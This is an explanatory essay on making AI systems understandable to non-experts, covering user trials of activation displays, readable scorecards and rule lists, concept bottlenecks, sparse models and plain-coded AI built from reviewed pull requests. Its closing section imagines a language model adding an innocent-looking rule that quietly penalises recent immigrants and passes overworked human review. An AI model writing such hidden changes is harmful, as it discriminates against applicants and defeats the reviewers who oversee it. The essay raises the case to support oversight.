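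The first session raises the same doubt. Without a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it, with the average error rising from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. The researchers infer that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't teach people about its underlying behaviour. Another possible reason is that the scores don't track the replies very well. The researchers had validated the scores mainly against the traits the chatbot was instructed to show.

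There is also some evidence on the other side, from a participant whose close reading of the chatbot's replies agreed with the activations. This participant noticed that the static sunburst showed mild empathy while the chatbot seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live scores, which the participant never saw, had fallen after a question about retirement savings and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns.

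Independent readers could settle much of this by rating the transcripts. An even better test for sycophancy is to state a false opinion to the chatbot and see whether its answer changes to match, which would catch deference even in replies that don't sound flattering. Until someone runs such tests, the trial is good evidence that ordinary people can follow a display of six traits through a conversation, but much weaker evidence that they understand the chatbot afterwards.

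The finding about overconfidence is also tentative. People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, although their ratings had not become more accurate. People with a display showed no significant rise. But a significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The researchers would need to compare the changes directly.

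### Experiments that learners run themselves

Readers of a sunburst are expected to trust it, but Lincroft and colleagues wanted non-experts to test a model's internals for themselves. They began with a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who ran the logit lens from a programming notebook and then pursued a question of their own. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, and actor and actress, followed by "pilot". "Steward" ranked high in the intermediate layers, but the top prediction in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

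Nine of the ten students who finished found something of potential interest. The student with the pilot prompt was rightly unsure what the finding proved, since one prompt can't establish a general tendency. Several students wanted to intervene in the model as well as observe it. Ten of the thirteen students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids researchers usually use to present the results. An unplanned discussion of why the model makes a prediction at every token of the prompt, not just at the end, took up much of the session. Some of the students who were most confident in their understanding at the start were less confident by the end. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a correction rather than a loss of understanding, because the same students were making competent observations.

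In response, the researchers built PatchLens, which replaces the code with a grid of words. The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. The researchers then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a trial of 61 people who had no formal background in AI.

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a web page that teaches how a language model calculates its next token by running GPT-2 in the visitor's browser. Visitors can type a sentence, follow it through the model, open any part to see the mathematics, and move a slider to see how the "temperature" setting changes the probabilities of the next token. In the developers' own study, with 90 participants, people understood the material better after using the page than after a blog post or a video. More than 490,000 people have used it. The page explains how the model works in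 much more detail than PatchLens does, but it doesn't let visitors move an activation from one run to another.

After using one of the two tools, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, compared with 3.25 expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the trial doesn't show which tool teaches more, though a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. One question depended on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught. Transformer Explainer users also started with more interest in AI. Nobody took the test before using the tools, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

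The groups differed far more in what they did. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Part of this gap comes from the tools' design. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and every unit of its tutorial suggests that users try one of their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already running. The result shows that non-experts will experiment when a tool encourages them to, but not that they would do so without encouragement.

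Participants' experiments mostly followed the tutorial's patterns. To show that a model has access only to what is in its prompt, the tutorial supplied a sentence about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier. One participant did the same with a favourite pet, and also asked the model for her mother's name, which she said she had given it the day before. Another applied a lesson on false arithmetic patterns to animals, telling the model that cats are made up of small mice and leaving it to complete the sentence about dogs.

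PatchLens users found their tool slightly less demanding than Transformer Explainer users found theirs, with a median of 7 out of 10 for mental effort against 8. But they were worse at judging what they had learned. They rated their understanding a little higher (3.45 out of 5 against 3.30) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). When the researchers put ratings and test results on a common scale, the ratings were higher than the results for six of nine topics with PatchLens and for one of nine with Transformer Explainer. The comparison is rough, since most topics had a single question. But the three topics on which PatchLens users did worst and overrated themselves most included two that people need to understand before taking a chatbot's advice: how a confident answer differs from a correct one, and how generating an answer differs from looking it up.

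### Scores that fell in every group

An earlier experiment seemed to show that language models are unusually hard to teach people about. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 people an interactive tutorial, the same tutorial as a plain document, or no tutorial, on one of four topics. The interactive tutorial on language models let people blank out a word in a sentence and watch the model's suggestions change as they edited the rest. Scores mostly rose on the other three topics but fell in all three groups on language models.

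Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness, and that learners need guided examples. Lincroft and colleagues suspect the problem was how the tutorial presented the model. Neither idea explains why scores also fell among people who had no tutorial. A simpler explanation is that the questions changed, since everyone would do worse if the second set was harder. For the interactive group, the first test asked how scientists might responsibly use a system that summarises research, and the second asked about a lawyer who drafts a court document with ChatGPT. Both sets also concern the risks of using a model and how to limit them, which playing with missing words teaches little about.

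The experiment is therefore poor evidence that interactive lessons fail for language models, but it isn't good evidence that they work either. Across all four topics, after adjusting for scores on the first test, the interactive group did not do significantly better than people who read the document or even those who had no tutorial. People in the interactive group also rated their own knowledge of AI higher than before, up from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, even though their scores on language models fell.

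### What a usable readout needs

None of these trials varied one design feature at a time, so the evidence for any particular feature is indirect. Four requirements still have some support.

A readout should use units people already understand. The philosophers struggled with heatmaps. PatchLens put words in the cells, and only about a tenth of its users complained of jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% for Transformer Explainer. But 38% of PatchLens users still had trouble working out what the rows, layers or values meant. People will also assume that a familiar word on a chart, such as "empathetic", has its everyday meaning, which may be why the audiobook narrator disagreed with the score. Huang and colleagues add that a display reporting what a model "believes" or "wants" may lead people to mistake statistical structure for intention.

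First experiments should come with guidance. The philosophers easily thought of questions but found it hard to turn them into experiments. The logit lens, for example, works best when the next word is a single predictable token, and one student studying rhyme had to rewrite her prompt before the model produced one. The PatchLens tutorial uses only examples that its makers have already checked, and the way users adapted those examples is the best evidence that guidance helps. But guidance also teaches people to ask the questions that the tutorial's author thought of, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to check a system. A loan applicant who has learned to test a chatbot for flattery may never think to test whether changing her birthplace changes the result.

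The limits of a result should appear next to it. A patch that changes nothing is informative to a researcher, but a beginner may conclude that the tool is broken. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and said, "I don't think I got it to work". In the sunburst trial, a participant with the static chart used it to guide the final ratings and called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although the live scores pointed strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. Labelling the chart underneath as a description of the instructions, not the conversation, might have prevented this. PatchLens puts explanations beside its results, but its users still overrated what they knew. Lincroft and colleagues say they have only partly met this requirement.

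Detail should be available on demand. TalkTuner shows only the most likely guess for each attribute until the user opens the rest, and Transformer Explainer hides the mathematics by default. Showing everything at once seems to have drawbacks. People consulted the live sunburst more often than the static one but found it less clear. PatchLens, which keeps its grid dense so that users can see a prediction develop across the layers, scored 59.1 out of 100 for usability, below the usual benchmark of 68. But Transformer Explainer also scored below the benchmark, so hiding detail isn't enough by itself. The designer also decides what to hide, and an obvious candidate is a weak validation result, such as the 0.34 for hallucination, which readers of the chart most need to see.

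### Whether more trust is a good result

Karny and colleagues report the higher trust in their first trial as a benefit of the display. Trust can be useful, since people who distrust a tool stop using it and then miss any warnings its display gives. But the chart in that trial made people no better at designing a chatbot and no more confident of predicting its behavior. If their trust did rise, they had learned nothing that would justify it. They may just have felt more comfortable because the system appeared open.

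TalkTuner produced a more sensible pattern, since trust went down as well as up. It fell when participants discovered stereotyped answers and rose when the panel showed a correct guess about who they were. Their reasoning was less sound in the second case, because a correct guess about a user is no evidence that the chatbot's advice is good. The woman with the "extra filter", for example, got worse answers when the chatbot had her gender right.

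A better trial would give people two chatbots with the same kind of display, one that flatters its users and one that doesn't. If the display raised trust in both by the same amount, it would only be reassuring people. If trust rose for the honest chatbot and fell for the flatterer, the display would be helping people tell them apart. The trial could also check whether people followed less of the flatterer's bad advice, since lower trust ratings alone don't protect them.

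Such a result would hold only for displays that show the activations accurately. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could quietly make its display show less sycophancy. Users might well trust the chatbot more as a result, even though it still flattered them as much as before.

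## Models simple enough to read whole

If a whole model fits on a page, people can read it themselves instead of trusting a readout. A model that small can't hold a conversation, but it may be enough for the predictions that lenders, courts and hospitals often make from a table of facts about a person.

### A loan scorecard, worked through

Suppose a lender fits a new scorecard to its records of past loans. On this card, more points mean more risk. One applicant missed a payment in March, has been in her job for three years, owes half a year's income and has some savings.

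| Question | Points for "yes" | Her answer | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you missed a payment in the past year? | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Have you been in your job for less than two years? | +1 | No | 0 |
| Do you owe more than a third of your yearly income? | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Do you have savings worth three months' rent? | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| Total | | | 2 |

A formula turns the score into an estimated risk that the applicant won't repay:

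risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − score))

Here e is about 2.718. A score of 0 means a risk of 4.7%, 1 means 11.9%, 2 means 26.9% and 3 means 50%. The lender approves scores of 1 or less, so it refuses her. Either of two changes would reverse the decision. Paying her debts down to a third of her income would lower her score to 1, and waiting until the missed payment was more than a year old would lower it to 0. She can also see that staying longer in her job won't help, because that question already adds no points to her score.

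She can also see from the card how the lender treats everyone else, which a letter about a single decision would not reveal. Four yes-or-no questions make 16 kinds of applicant, few enough to check one by one. Applicants with a recent missed payment get a loan only if all three other answers are in their favour, while those without one get a loan unless all three count against them.

She does have to add up the points. No two point values on the lender's old card together reached the pass mark of 50, so only applicants with a steady job, punctual payments and savings got a loan, even though the card looked as if a good payment record could make up for a new job.

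### Rule lists, trees and curves

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of a rule list, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
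4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are so many possible lists that checking them all could take longer than the universe will last. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them without checking them, and it took under a minute on the Florida data.

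A reader of a small decision tree starts at the top question and follows the branch for each answer until she reaches a decision.

An additive model is closer to a scorecard, but it replaces the fixed points with a curve for each fact:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(years in job)

The applicant looks up her income on the first graph, her debts on the second and so on, and adds up the results. A curve can show that risk drops sharply during the first year in a job and then hardly changes. The explainable boosting machine, a popular version of this kind of model, learns the curves through many small corrections, one fact at a time, and can add graphs for pairs of facts that matter in combination. With thirty facts it produces at least thirty graphs, so a reader can still study each one but can't take in the whole model at a glance.

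### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like these. Her argument has five premises:

1. Some decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, can seriously harm people if the model is wrong.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
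3. Nobody can tell which explanations are the wrong ones, so nobody can safely rely on any of them.
4. For most of these decisions, a readable model exists that is as accurate as the opaque one.
5. Finding it costs less than the harm a flawed opaque model can do.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed by working on low-stakes problems, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake hardly matters.

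Rudin discusses COMPAS, a secret risk tool used by courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model can use race to approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

That is a good objection to explanations that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which covers one decision and can be exactly true. Rudin replies that a lender can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Sending her several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, would largely solve that problem, but the scorecard also shows her the rule used to decide.

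The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Rudin defends it with what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models with accuracy close to the best achievable on the data. Limited data can't single out one model, so this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory, not a proof. A large set could still contain only complicated models, as it surely does for recognising a face from pixels.

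The theory also implies that models in the set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. An applicant might fail one scorecard and pass another that predicts just as well, and reading the scorecard the lender used won't tell her why the lender chose it.

### How accurate the simple models are

The rule list uses age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false alarms in Broward County, but doesn't print the rates, so both could be mediocre. The rule list is also less exposed to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

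A related program, RiskSLIM, produced a five-line scorecard for predicting arrest within three years of release. Having two or more prior arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24. Being 40 or over subtracts one, and the other two lines add points for other details of the arrest record. The predicted risk ranges from 11.9% at a score of −1 to 95.3% at a score of 4. A man released at 24 with two prior arrests, who meets none of the other conditions, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. If he were released at 25 instead, he would score 1, and his predicted risk would be 50%.

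The medical evidence in the article is thinner. Rudin cites research on medical records in which logistic regression, the method behind the loan formula above, did as well as deep neural networks. Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems, but mostly build them by hand. One of her collaborators had spent months adding and removing items from one before he finished it with RiskSLIM.

She also cites her work on records of New York's power grid, where the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and fix mistakes in the data. Her other example is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as opaque ones, and an additive one won a prize.

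All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, and much of it comes from Rudin's own projects. It is a strong reason to try a readable model first, but not to assume that one will always match an opaque model's accuracy. The milder of the two laws she suggests fits this evidence well. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one was on the same task, which would test the fourth premise case by case.

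### Where a readable model falls short

Images and ordinary text don't come in meaningful columns, so no one can write a useful scorecard for individual pixels. Rudin accepts this and describes image models that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, adding up the weighted similarities to reach the decision. These models are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. A neural network still calculates each similarity, though, so a reader can see that the model counts two throats as alike but not whether the reason was the colour or the lighting.

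The same thing can happen on a scorecard. If one line reads "credit agency score below 600: +2", applicants can read the card but can't tell how the agency calculated their score, because its formula is secret. It can also be less obvious what the data measure. The criminal-justice models predict arrest, not crime, so if the police stop young men more often, the points will partly reflect whom the police chose to stop.

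A readable rule can also be unjust. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole scorecard on which, as Rudin recounts, men got points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The Florida rule list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. Rudin treats sex as optional in that model, so a court could ask for a version without it. The main benefit of a readable rule is that anyone can find the objectionable line and argue about it, though only someone with power over the rule can remove it.

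Lenders often object that applicants would game a published scorecard. Rudin answers that a score people can game was badly designed, since raising a credit score ought to require becoming more creditworthy. For example, an applicant could pass a question about savings by borrowing three months' rent from her brother for a day. The lender could prevent this by asking for six months of bank statements, while still publishing the scorecard.

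Finally, people still have to read a one-page model carefully to notice its faults. In the experiments with New York flat prices, people who could see a short formula were often worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger for auditors and defence lawyers, who look for faults, than for a clerk with a hundred files to process.

### Concept bottlenecks

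Researchers have tried to build some of this readability into language models. One way is to add a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. People or software label each training example with the concepts it contains, and the model learns to predict both these labels and the final answer. The model computes its answer as a simple sum over the concepts, much as a lender adds up the lines of a scorecard to decide on a loan.

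*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to text generation and to text classification, the latter on datasets of more than 500,000 samples. Sorting news stories takes only a few concepts, such as sport and business, while a general chatbot needs thousands.

A bottleneck can also leak information that its labels don't mention. A unit labelled "sports" may come to carry information about gender as well, because that helps the model predict the next word. The sum would still be correct, but a reader who saw the label would have no reason to suspect that gender contributed to it.

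### Models with most connections removed

OpenAI researchers tried to simplify the connections instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest connection weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a given task, called a circuit. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

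One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One part detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. To close the quotation, the model copies the second part's value from the position where the first part detected the opening mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. Correctly predicting a mistake they had not yet seen is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label would be.

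Gao and colleagues spent about one day of a researcher's time analyzing each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. Removing more weights made the models easier to read but worse at predicting code. The researchers call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match the leading models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights. They also report early results from training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary one, so the ordinary model might not have to be replaced.

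A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can each be explained separately, unlike those of ordinary models. But a model can still have millions of nonzero weights, so its circuits fit on a page but the whole model does not.

### Steerling and Clarity

The company Guide Labs has scaled the concept bottleneck much further with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). To get the concept labels, the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the text.

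Steerling starts from a block of 64 blanks and fills in the tokens it is surest of first. Just before the output, a concept module splits the activation into parts, so that the score for each possible token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts on its own during training. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any token. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module accounts for 89% of the scores in the version tuned to follow instructions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an answer a reader could put into words.

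The module also contains only about 4% of the model's weights. It can show that "wildlife" made the word "lion" more likely, but the ordinary layers before it determined that "wildlife" was relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

To test the concept names, the researchers showed nine annotators the words most typical of a concept and asked them to name it themselves. The annotators judged 55% of the word lists clearly recognisable and 17% incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, people rated the machine-written names slightly higher than human ones, 3.98 against 3.50 out of 5. This is decent evidence that the names suit the training text. To judge whether they also suit what the model does with each concept, the researchers relied on another language model.

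A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that a model trained to match labels could look interpretable even if the named concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection because every named concept in it changes the scores, but the concern about leaking labels remains.

Steering the model, here by turning a concept up or down, does not settle how the model uses that concept. In the first version, steering brought out the chosen concept more strongly than a written request did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the quality of the text fell from 1.59 to 0.97. The researchers then trained the model to produce a concept's typical words whenever they turned that concept up. This improved steering but made it weaker evidence of how the model uses the concept when nobody is steering.

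Guide Labs describes Steerling as competitive. Before instruction tuning, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. Steerling was therefore about 6 points below the average of the other models in the first comparison and 12 in the second, and all of those models are old by the standards of late 2026. Because the models also differ in data and computing power, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the concept module. In experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the loss in performance from the module did not grow with model size.

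Non-experts can use the tuned model through Clarity, a chat platform that Guide Labs opened by invitation in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) shows a user asking about African animals. A panel lists the concepts behind each part of the answer, with "Wildlife" prominent, and the user increases "Marine Sea Life" to get more about fish. At launch, the panel could not show which words in the user's question had influenced the answer, which is what a rejected applicant would most want to know.

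The panel also shows passages from the training data that are similar to the answer. In the technical paper, Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages caused the answer, although Guide Labs said in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model could trace any token to its training data. A user who sees a passage beside an answer could easily take it for the source.

Plant and Guo end with an example in which a model, asked to describe a computer scientist, described a man. When they turned down the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that people could have more confidence in the chatbot's help with hiring. That conclusion doesn't follow, because turning down a concept works partly by making its typical words less likely to appear, so the model could stop writing "he" and still favor male applicants. An employer could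 test for this by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

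## AI systems written as readable code

Ordinary software can stay readable even when it is much longer than a one-page scorecard, because programmers divide it into named parts. Someone who hasn't read the rest of a payroll program can still open the part that calculates overtime and check it. A plain-coded AI system would be divided in the same way, with most of its behaviour in program code rather than trained weights. Writing such a system by hand takes too much labour for most of the jobs people now give to neural networks. But language models write code quickly, so an opaque model might be able to build a readable system.

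### Building an AI by pull request

In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed a way to do this, which they call constructability. Training corrects a neural network through adjustments to its weights that nobody can read. Segerie and Gédéon want developers to correct mistakes with pull requests instead. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people review before it takes effect. The process would go roughly like this:

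1. Developers start with a simple program. It may include small neural networks for narrow jobs, such as spotting a petal in a photograph.
2. They run the program on tests or in a simulation until it makes a mistake.
3. A language model writes a change to the code that should correct the mistake.
4. Automatic tests, other models and people review the change. If it passes, the developers accept it and look for the next mistake.
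5. When the program works well enough, people audit it and take out any ability it shouldn't have.
6. The developers put the audited program into use. The language model that wrote it stays in the lab.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a retired applicant because it doesn't count her pension as income. If the software is a neural network, training it on more pensioners' applications might correct this, but it might also change decisions about other people for no visible reason. In a plain-coded system, the language model would propose a line of code that counts pensions as income, and a reviewer could read it and see whom it affects.

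The model that writes the code can be as opaque as any chatbot, because users rely only on the code. Segerie and Gédéon want to keep the model isolated because they accept that nobody can guarantee it is safe.

Segerie and Gédéon also want the AI to write separate functions for separate tasks instead of one program that does everything. They follow Eric Drexler's earlier proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems work together in place of a single general agent. Their household robot would have one function for washing the dishes and another for walking the dog. Each function is easier to read and test alone, but someone still has to check how the functions interact, for example when the dog is in the kitchen while the robot is washing the dishes.

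### Chess, Minecraft and flowers

The best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that was already stronger than any human player before it used deep learning. Until 2020 its developers improved it through small changes to the code, and an automatic system tested each one. Segerie and Gédéon report that it gained more than 700 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, while its code stayed about the same length. The difference between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw worth half a point:

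expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

For a difference of 700 this gives 0.98, so the improved version could expect about 98 points from 100 games against the old one. That is a very large improvement for a program that hardly grew. But chess is extremely well suited to testing, because its rules are fixed and a computer can check the result. Stockfish's developers also added a neural network in 2020.

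Voyager plays the video game Minecraft using short programs, called skills, that GPT-4 writes. Later skills can reuse earlier ones. Anyone who reads code can see what Voyager is able to do. Segerie and Gédéon propose checking the whole collection before the system runs and deleting skills such as fighting humans. In Eureka, a language model writes the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training. These formulas are short and do better than those written by human experts. Eureka is weaker evidence that AI systems can be written as readable code, because only the formula is readable, not the agent that learns from it.

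Segerie and Gédéon also built a small prototype that recognises one class of flower in photographs. They trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the central disk, then combined them into a flower-head detector that was right 85% of the time. The full system was right 76% of the time on a set of images where guessing would be right half the time. An ordinary network reached 92%, so the readable version made three times as many mistakes. It was also only partly readable, since a person could see that it looked for petals but not how it recognised one.

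### Conjecture's roadmap

The company Conjecture set out a broader plan in its roadmap for 2025 and beyond, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*. Conjecture observes that engineers usually have to understand something before they can make it do more. When a program grows beyond what its programmers understand, it becomes too brittle for them to extend. Neural networks don't have this limit, because developers can make them more capable by adding data, without understanding them any better. Conjecture wants to restore the limit, so that developers have to understand AI systems to make them more capable.

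The roadmap also argues that simple systems make it easier to hold people responsible. Suppose someone at Facebook added a line to a hand-written recommendation program that made members of an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could identify the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who asked for it, and could clear everyone else. If a trained network had the same effect, the company could blame the algorithm. The argument seems right for a line that blatant, provided the court can get the code. It is less clear who is responsible when a language model wrote the line. The person who approved it is the obvious candidate, but blaming them is only fair if they had time to read it.

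Conjecture divides the work into five phases. The first is a platform called Tactics, on which people can write a short program that calls a language model and put it online. The second is a new programming language, CTAC, designed for such programs. A single line can ask a model for a random fluffy animal and store the answer. A lender could just as easily write:

reliable = $do("Is this applicant reliable?")

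Anyone can read that line, but it doesn't show what the model will count as reliable, and the answer still comes from opaque weights. Code of this kind makes the order of the steps readable, but it doesn't make what happens inside each step any clearer.

The third phase is to combine many small programs without losing track of them. People could review a program before it runs, pause it while it runs, and read a record of what it did. Conjecture uses Voyager as a warning. Voyager wrote some sensible skills, such as one for crafting a chest, but it also wrote "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one skill for catching fish and let the number vary. When a collection grows like this, people can still read each line, but soon nobody can keep track of the whole.

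Conjecture's fourth phase deals with things that it concedes are too difficult to write as code, such as a style of writing. A trained model would have to supply them, so Conjecture wants to teach models one piece of knowledge at a time and check what each piece changed. Ideally it would start from an "empty" language model that had learned patterns but no facts, but it says such a model is too expensive for it to build. The last phase, cognitive emulation, would produce systems that solve problems by the steps a person would take, so that people could follow and audit them.

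Little seems to have come of this in public. By August 2025, Conjecture was advertising on its product page for new partners for Tactics, a platform it called the foundation of cognitive emulation. Tactics belongs to the first phase, so even if it succeeded, we would learn little about whether the harder phases can work.

### Whether general ability needs large networks

Both plans assume that a system can be widely capable without relying mainly on a large trained network. Segerie and Gédéon recognise this as the crux and estimate how much code would be needed. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleep, would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, the system would need 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS has. Human programmers have already written programs of that size, and language models would write them faster.

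The estimate of the number of concepts is probably high enough, but ten lines of code for each may be too few. The prototype, for example, detects petals with a trained network instead of ten lines of code. Much of what people know about how things look or sound may also need trained networks. Ordinary knowledge also includes many small facts that depend on one another, such as that tyres are usually black, and a program would need a way to decide which ones matter at a given moment.

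Segerie and Gédéon reply that human programmers have been slow and expensive, so hand-written image recognition may have failed for lack of labour. Language models have become far better at writing code since 2024, which removes that obstacle but doesn't show that readable code can match trained networks. The leading general-purpose systems of 2026 are still large trained networks. The premise looks sound for decisions made from a table of facts, where Rudin found that short rules often do as well as opaque models, but it remains a guess for open conversation. A good test would be to write a program in readable code that tells simple children's stories, and compare it with a very small language model trained to do the same.

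Competitors may not wait for the answer. Segerie and Gédéon's plan needs an international agreement to keep powerful models inside labs, and they say the world doesn't seem to be heading that way. Conjecture assumes nobody goes straight for superintelligence. These are serious problems for a plan to replace the leading models, but they matter much less to a lender, which can use a plain-coded system for its own decisions without anybody else's agreement.

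### Who reads the code

Reading 100 million lines at one line a second would take more than three years without sleep. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need 125 working years. No one person will read it all, so the plan depends on many people each reading the changes as they arrive.

The best evidence on whether they would comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

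The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, those percentages give roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
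| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before, but about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. The share of pull requests with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers at the company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes after AI-authored changes were no more common than new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures would also miss a rule that treats some applicants unfairly, because the software would run normally and nobody at the company would have a reason to undo the change.

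There is a similar pattern in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. This suggests the gap has more to do with how certain contributors work than with reviewers neglecting AI-written code in particular.

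AI reviewers don't seem to relieve people of the work, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. Its interviews suggest that developers often turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

Conjecture's roadmap contains a story about readable code that nobody understands. A former Oracle employee described the company's database as millions of lines of code with thousands of interacting settings. After changing a single line, programmers ran millions of tests, which took days, and then adjusted settings until the failures went away. Conjecture tells the story to show how bad neural networks are, since they don't even have code to look at. But the story is at least as good a reason to doubt that code will stay understandable just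 because people can read it.

### Code that looks innocent

A reviewer who does read every line can still miss what a line is for. Programmers even hold a competition, the Underhanded C Contest, for code that looks innocent and does something malicious. Suppose a language model adds this rule to a lender's software:

if years of local records < 5, then counted income = 0.9 × income

Under this rule, an applicant who moved to the country three years ago now needs about £44,400 to meet a £40,000 requirement. The rule doesn't mention birthplace and looks like ordinary caution about people whose past the lender can't check, so a reviewer with fifty other changes to read would probably approve it.

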